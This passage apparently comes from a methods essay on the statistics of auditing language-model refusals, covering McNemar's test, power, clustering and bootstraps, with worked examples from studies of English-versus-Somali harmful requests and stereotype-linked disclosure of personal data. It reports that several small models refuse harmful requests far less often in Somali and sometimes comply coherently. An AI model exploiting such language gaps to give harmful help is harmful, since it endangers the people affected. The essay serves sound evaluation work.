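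*The Instability of Safety* found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed outcome across seeds even at temperature 0, and attributed these changes to rounding and to inconsistent judging of the responses. For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 changes came from the judge alone.

Even if temperature 0 made outputs perfectly repeatable, it could still hide a real effect or exaggerate a small one. Suppose the first token determines whether a model refuses, and only two tokens are possible. If the probability of refusal is 10% for one group and 40% for another, the model always answers both groups at temperature 0, and the 30-point gap disappears. If the probabilities are 49% and 51%, it always answers the first group and always refuses the second. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower temperature.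 Lo kept the providers' default settings, which are closer to what renters would encounter.

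## Two audits that rest on a few changed answers

An audit of hundreds of prompts can depend on a handful, because McNemar's test uses only the discordant prompts, those whose answers change between conditions. Two studies from 2026 illustrate this problem. One compares refusals in English and Somali, and the other compares questions that describe a person in neutral or stereotyped terms. Neither varies who the user claims to be, but both send matched prompts under two conditions and count the answers that change, so the same statistics apply as in an audit of identity effects.

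### Refusals in English and Somali

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali. Each model received each prompt once, at temperature 0. A Claude model classified each response as refused, complied or unclear. Models should refuse these requests, so a low refusal rate is a failure.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Refused only in English | Refused only in Somali | Exact p |
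|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 (88 to 98) | 93 | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 78 (68 to 87) | 82 | 4 | 5.8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 71 (61 to 80) | 73 | 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 (31 to 50) | 40 | 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. Dahir drew 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, kept each prompt's English and Somali results together, and recomputed the gap. Dahir did this 10,000 times, and each interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

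This method fails for a refusal rate of exactly 100%, because every draw also gives 100% and the interval has no width. For Llama's and Gemma's English rates, Dahir therefore used the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. When all n prompts are refused, its lower end is

n / (n + 1.96²)

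or 96% for 100 prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this interval or a Bayesian one for small evaluations. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short.

The gaps in refusals are far too large to be due to chance, but few of the changed answers gave harmful help. Of Llama's 93 changed answers, 12 complied and 81 were unclear, meaning incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Some of the unclear answers deflected or asked a question, which other auditors would count as soft refusals.

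When the outcome is compliance instead, the results no longer agree across models. Llama and Gemma complied with no English prompts but with 12 and 10 Somali ones, respectively. Every change in these two models was therefore towards compliance in Somali, and the exact p-values are 0.0005 and 0.002. Qwen complied with four prompts in each language. Aya showed the opposite difference, complying with 17 prompts in English and 4 in Somali, with a p-value of at most 0.007. Dahir also checked the Somali compliances and found nine coherent, all from Gemma.

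Dahir added 50 harmless Somali requests to test whether the models could use the language at all. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, and the other three models each did so for 2% or fewer. A model may therefore fail to refuse a Somali prompt because it cannot understand or write the language. Pairing each prompt with its translation cannot separate this from a weaker tendency to refuse, since translation can affect both.

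### Ten changes in one direction

In the second study, *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether stereotypes make a model more likely to reveal personal information. Qwen-2.5-7B answered questions using invented documents, each containing one personal detail, such as an email address, that the model was told not to reveal. Each question asked for a named person's detail. One version added a neutral phrase, such as "who is from a Spanish-speaking family", and another a phrase based on a stereotype, such as "who comes from a religious immigrant family".

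The audit used 100 questions for each of four cultures. For the Latin American set, the refusal rate rose from 19% with the neutral phrases to 29% with the stereotyped ones. Ten questions changed from answered to refused, and none changed the other way (p = 0.002). Refusals did not change significantly in the other three sets.

The p-value comes from the exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each changed answer as the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses all land heads with probability (1/2)¹⁰, and all land tails with the same probability, so p is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.002. When all m discordant prompts go one way, the two-sided p-value is

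p = 2^(1 − m)

The p-value is smallest when all the changed answers go in the same direction, and even then significance at the 5% level takes at least six changed answers. When Li, Fan and Zhuang repeated the test on a larger Qwen model, the disclosure rate in the same set fell by three points with p = 0.25, the lowest value that three changed answers can produce.

Multiplying 0.002 by four to correct for the four cultures gives 0.008, so the result remains significant. However, this was not the main test in their registered plan. After registering the plan, they changed the safeguard, the wording of the questions and the main outcome, and they describe all their tests as exploratory.

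### Which version of the test to use

The chi-square version of McNemar's test squares the z statistic, so it gives the same p-value as the normal approximation. The mid-p version halves the exact p-value when all the changes are in the same direction. The last row below is the invented audit from the Gemma-3 section.

| Split | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.046 |
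| 5 to 0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| 14 to 6 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.074 |

Fagerland and colleagues compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. At the 5% level, the exact test gave a false positive only 2.0% of the time on average, so it is much less able to detect real effects than it could be. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The chi-square test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, accept the chi-square test if slightly exceeding 5% is tolerable, and advise against ever using the exact test.

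The tests differ less in larger audits. In simulations with 500 prompts, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the exact test typically detected a real difference 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the mid-p and chi-square tests.

The chi-square test is still a poor choice when an audit has very few discordant prompts. Its good average false positive rate includes many simulated studies with three or fewer discordant prompts, where the test can never reach significance. With exactly four, it gives a false positive whenever all four change in the same direction, which happens by chance 12.5% of the time. An auditor can see how many discordant prompts there are, so the false positive rate for that number matters more than the average. For the mid-p test, that rate stays below 8% for any number of discordant prompts.

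The split of 14 to 6 is not significant under any version of the test. Whether five changes in one direction are significant depends on the version, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results.

### How many discordant prompts an audit needs

Auditors usually plan an audit by its number of prompts, but the ability to detect an effect depends on how many will be discordant. Let d be the share of prompts that are discordant and g the gap in refusal rates. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, Kotawala's formula requires

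n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

prompts, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The g² in the numerator is usually negligible. If s is the net share of discordant prompts that favor one side, so that g = d × s, the number of discordant prompts needed is about 7.85/s².

| Expected split of discordant prompts | Net share s | Discordant prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.6 | 22 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.4 | 49 |
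| 3 to 2 | 0.2 | 196 |

In the invented audit, 20 of the 1,000 prompts (2%) were discordant, and they split 7 to 3. If those are the true proportions, an auditor needs about 49 discordant prompts, and therefore about 2,450 prompts in total, to detect the effect reliably. With only 20 discordant prompts, the chance of a significant result is about 42%.

Kotawala also warns against adapting calculators designed for independent samples. A common shortcut is to multiply their answer by one minus the correlation between the paired outcomes. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. G*Power, one of the programs in that comparison, has a separate calculation for McNemar's test, according to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*.

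### Why ten changed answers may not be ten facts

The coin-tossing argument assumes the tosses are independent. Li, Fan and Zhuang used only 15 stereotyped phrases for their 100 Latin American questions, so several questions shared each phrase. If a phrase makes the model more cautious, it may turn several answers into refusals at once, and those refusals would all be evidence about the same phrase.

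*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, advises against treating observations as independent when they belong to the same unit of treatment assignment. Here the treatment is the phrase, so the simplest remedy is to toss one coin per phrase instead of one per question. If the ten new refusals came from ten phrases, p is still 0.002, but if they came from four, p is 2^(1 − 4), or 0.125.

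A less drastic remedy keeps the size of each phrase's effect. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers with those of their relatives, used a version of McNemar's test by Durkalski and colleagues for this purpose. If every phrase has the same number of questions, and D is the number of changes toward refusal minus the number away from it for one phrase, the statistic becomes

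z = ΣD / sqrt(ΣD²)

where both sums run over phrases. Ten phrases with one change each give 10/√10, or 3.16, the same as McNemar's z. Four phrases with three, three, three and one changes give 10/√28, or 1.89, which is no longer significant.

The paper does not list refusals by phrase, but analyzing disclosures by phrase is nearly equivalent, because almost every response either disclosed the requested detail or refused. The model disclosed the detail 80 times and refused 19 times with the neutral phrases, and disclosed it 70 times and refused 29 times with the stereotyped phrases. Only one response in each condition did neither. With the stereotyped phrases, eleven questions lost a disclosure and one gained one, and these counts are consistent only if all ten new refusals replaced disclosures.

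Li, Fan and Zhuang removed each of the 15 phrases in turn and recalculated the 10-point drop in disclosure. It stayed between 7.4 and 11.8 points, so no single phrase produced the whole effect. But removing one phrase reduced the drop to 7.4 points, which means that its five or six questions accounted for three of the net ten lost disclosures. No phrase accounted for more, so the ten new refusals came from at least four phrases. If the phrases had equal numbers of questions, the z above could therefore be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.16.

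They also report that the drop was concentrated in the 11 phrases taken from a published collection of stereotypes (12.7 points, p = 0.012), with no significant effect in the four they wrote themselves (p = 1.000). The percentages and p-values imply that ten of the 11 lost disclosures came from about 71 questions in the first group, and one came from about 29 in the second. If losses were equally likely in both groups, there would still be a more than 10% chance that the second group had at most one. This is too little data to establish that the source of the phrase matters.

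Clustering is less of a problem for the Somali results. Llama's refusals changed for 93 of the 100 prompts, all in the same direction. The smallest of the seven topics had ten prompts and only seven prompts were unchanged overall, so every topic had at least three changes. Even if each topic counts as a single coin toss, the two-sided p-value is 2^(1 − 7), or 0.016.

Small correlations can matter when clusters are large. Kotawala gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the required number of prompts as

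1 + (average cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

where the correlation is between the paired differences of two prompts in the same cluster. For one pair of models on a general-knowledge test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each, a correlation of only 0.036 raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621.

### A bootstrap over 15 phrases

Li, Fan and Zhuang did allow for clustering in one analysis of disclosure. They drew 15 phrases at random from the original 15, with repeats allowed, and kept all the questions for each phrase together. They repeated this 2,000 times and got a 95% interval of 2.8 to 18.4 points for the drop, compared with 3.5 to 16.5 when clustering is ignored.

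A bootstrap can only resample the clusters it has, so with few clusters it can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose that refusals rise for four of 15 phrases and do not change for the other 11. No draw can show a fall in refusals, and a draw shows no change only if it misses all four phrases, which happens with probability (11/15)¹⁵, or about 1%. The 95% interval therefore excludes zero, even though a two-sided sign test on the four changed phrases gives p = 0.125. A bootstrap over individual prompts has the same flaw. If four of 100 prompts change, all in the same direction, only about 1.7% of draws miss all four.

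No number of clusters guarantees a reliable test. *Cluster-Robust Inference* says that tests based on standard errors that allow for clusters can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavorable ones. The worst cases include those in which one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest. The guide recommends routinely checking results with a wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomly changes the signs of its residuals.

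The neutral phrases are an even bigger problem because there were only three, and two of them supplied 92 of the 100 questions. The bootstrap resampled the stereotyped phrases but kept the neutral ones fixed, so its interval omits the uncertainty from choosing those three.

Li, Fan and Zhuang tested this by replacing the three neutral phrases with seven others. Disclosure fell from 80% to 70%, the same rate as with the stereotyped phrases. Eight questions now differed in each direction, so the estimated drop was zero, which lies outside the bootstrap interval. They give no refusal count for the new phrases. But if almost every response was still either a disclosure or a refusal, the refusal rate was about 30%, and the original 10-point gap in refusals would disappear too.

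The ten changes are real differences between two particular sets of phrases, but they are poor evidence that stereotypes make the model refuse, because a different set of neutral phrases would probably have removed the gap. The null results for the other cultures are not strong evidence of equal treatment either, since Li, Fan and Zhuang estimate that each comparison could reliably detect only changes in disclosure of about 11 points or more.

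### When the model refuses nothing

McNemar's test is no help when a model refuses nothing, as with GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B in the career-advice audit, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. The auditor can still calculate how high the refusal rate might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent answers without a refusal is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

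*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, calls this the rule of three and recommends it for samples above 30. The auditor can change the 0.05 to use a different confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for early trials with no adverse events.

For the audit's 30 prompts, the bound is 9.5%. Each model's 240 responses were to eight versions of those same 30 prompts, so they do not lower the bound to about 1.2%. The same calculation bounds the share of prompts that are discordant between any two identities, and the gap in refusal rates cannot exceed that share. This result is therefore compatible with a gap as large as the 8.3 points between Gemma's Black and White biographies. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 independent prompts.

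The medical guide also includes a question about how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects. In the career-advice audit, a program searched for typical refusal phrases, so it would have missed refusals with unusual wording. Lo's count of zero refusals in the housing audit has a similar weakness.

Audits without refusals are likely to become more common if models refuse fewer harmless requests. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* states that such refusals have largely converged toward zero, but the only source it cites is a 2021 paper, which is older than both models in the audit. The audits described earlier are better evidence. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, and half of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' 16 models refused less than 1% of prompts. If a model refuses 1% of prompts under each of two conditions, at most 2% can be discordant. In an audit of 300 prompts that is six, the minimum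 needed for significance under the exact test, and only when all six change in the same direction.

One response is to measure something else, such as tone. The career-advice audit reports that GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", for younger men than for older women born in the United States (p = 0.012 when the younger men were also born there). But it made 28 comparisons between identities on each of four measures for two models, or 224 tests, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 11 p-values below 0.05. Correcting for even the 28 comparisons on one measure would require a p-value below 0.0018, and none of the published ones is that low. A single planned comparison of all younger with all older identities would have been easier to interpret. Hedging is also a different outcome from refusal, and a difference in tone may matter much less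 to the user.

The auditor can instead add borderline prompts, which the model sometimes refuses. This produces more discordant prompts for the same number of requests, but the measured gap then applies to borderline requests, as in the GPT-3.5 audit. Suppose the model refuses one group 20 percentage points more often on borderline requests, and these make up 1% of what people ask. If the model answers everything else, the overall gap is 0.2 percentage points. An auditor who knows how common borderline requests are can report both gaps. An auditor who doesn't can report only the gap on borderline requests, and should explain how they chose the prompts.
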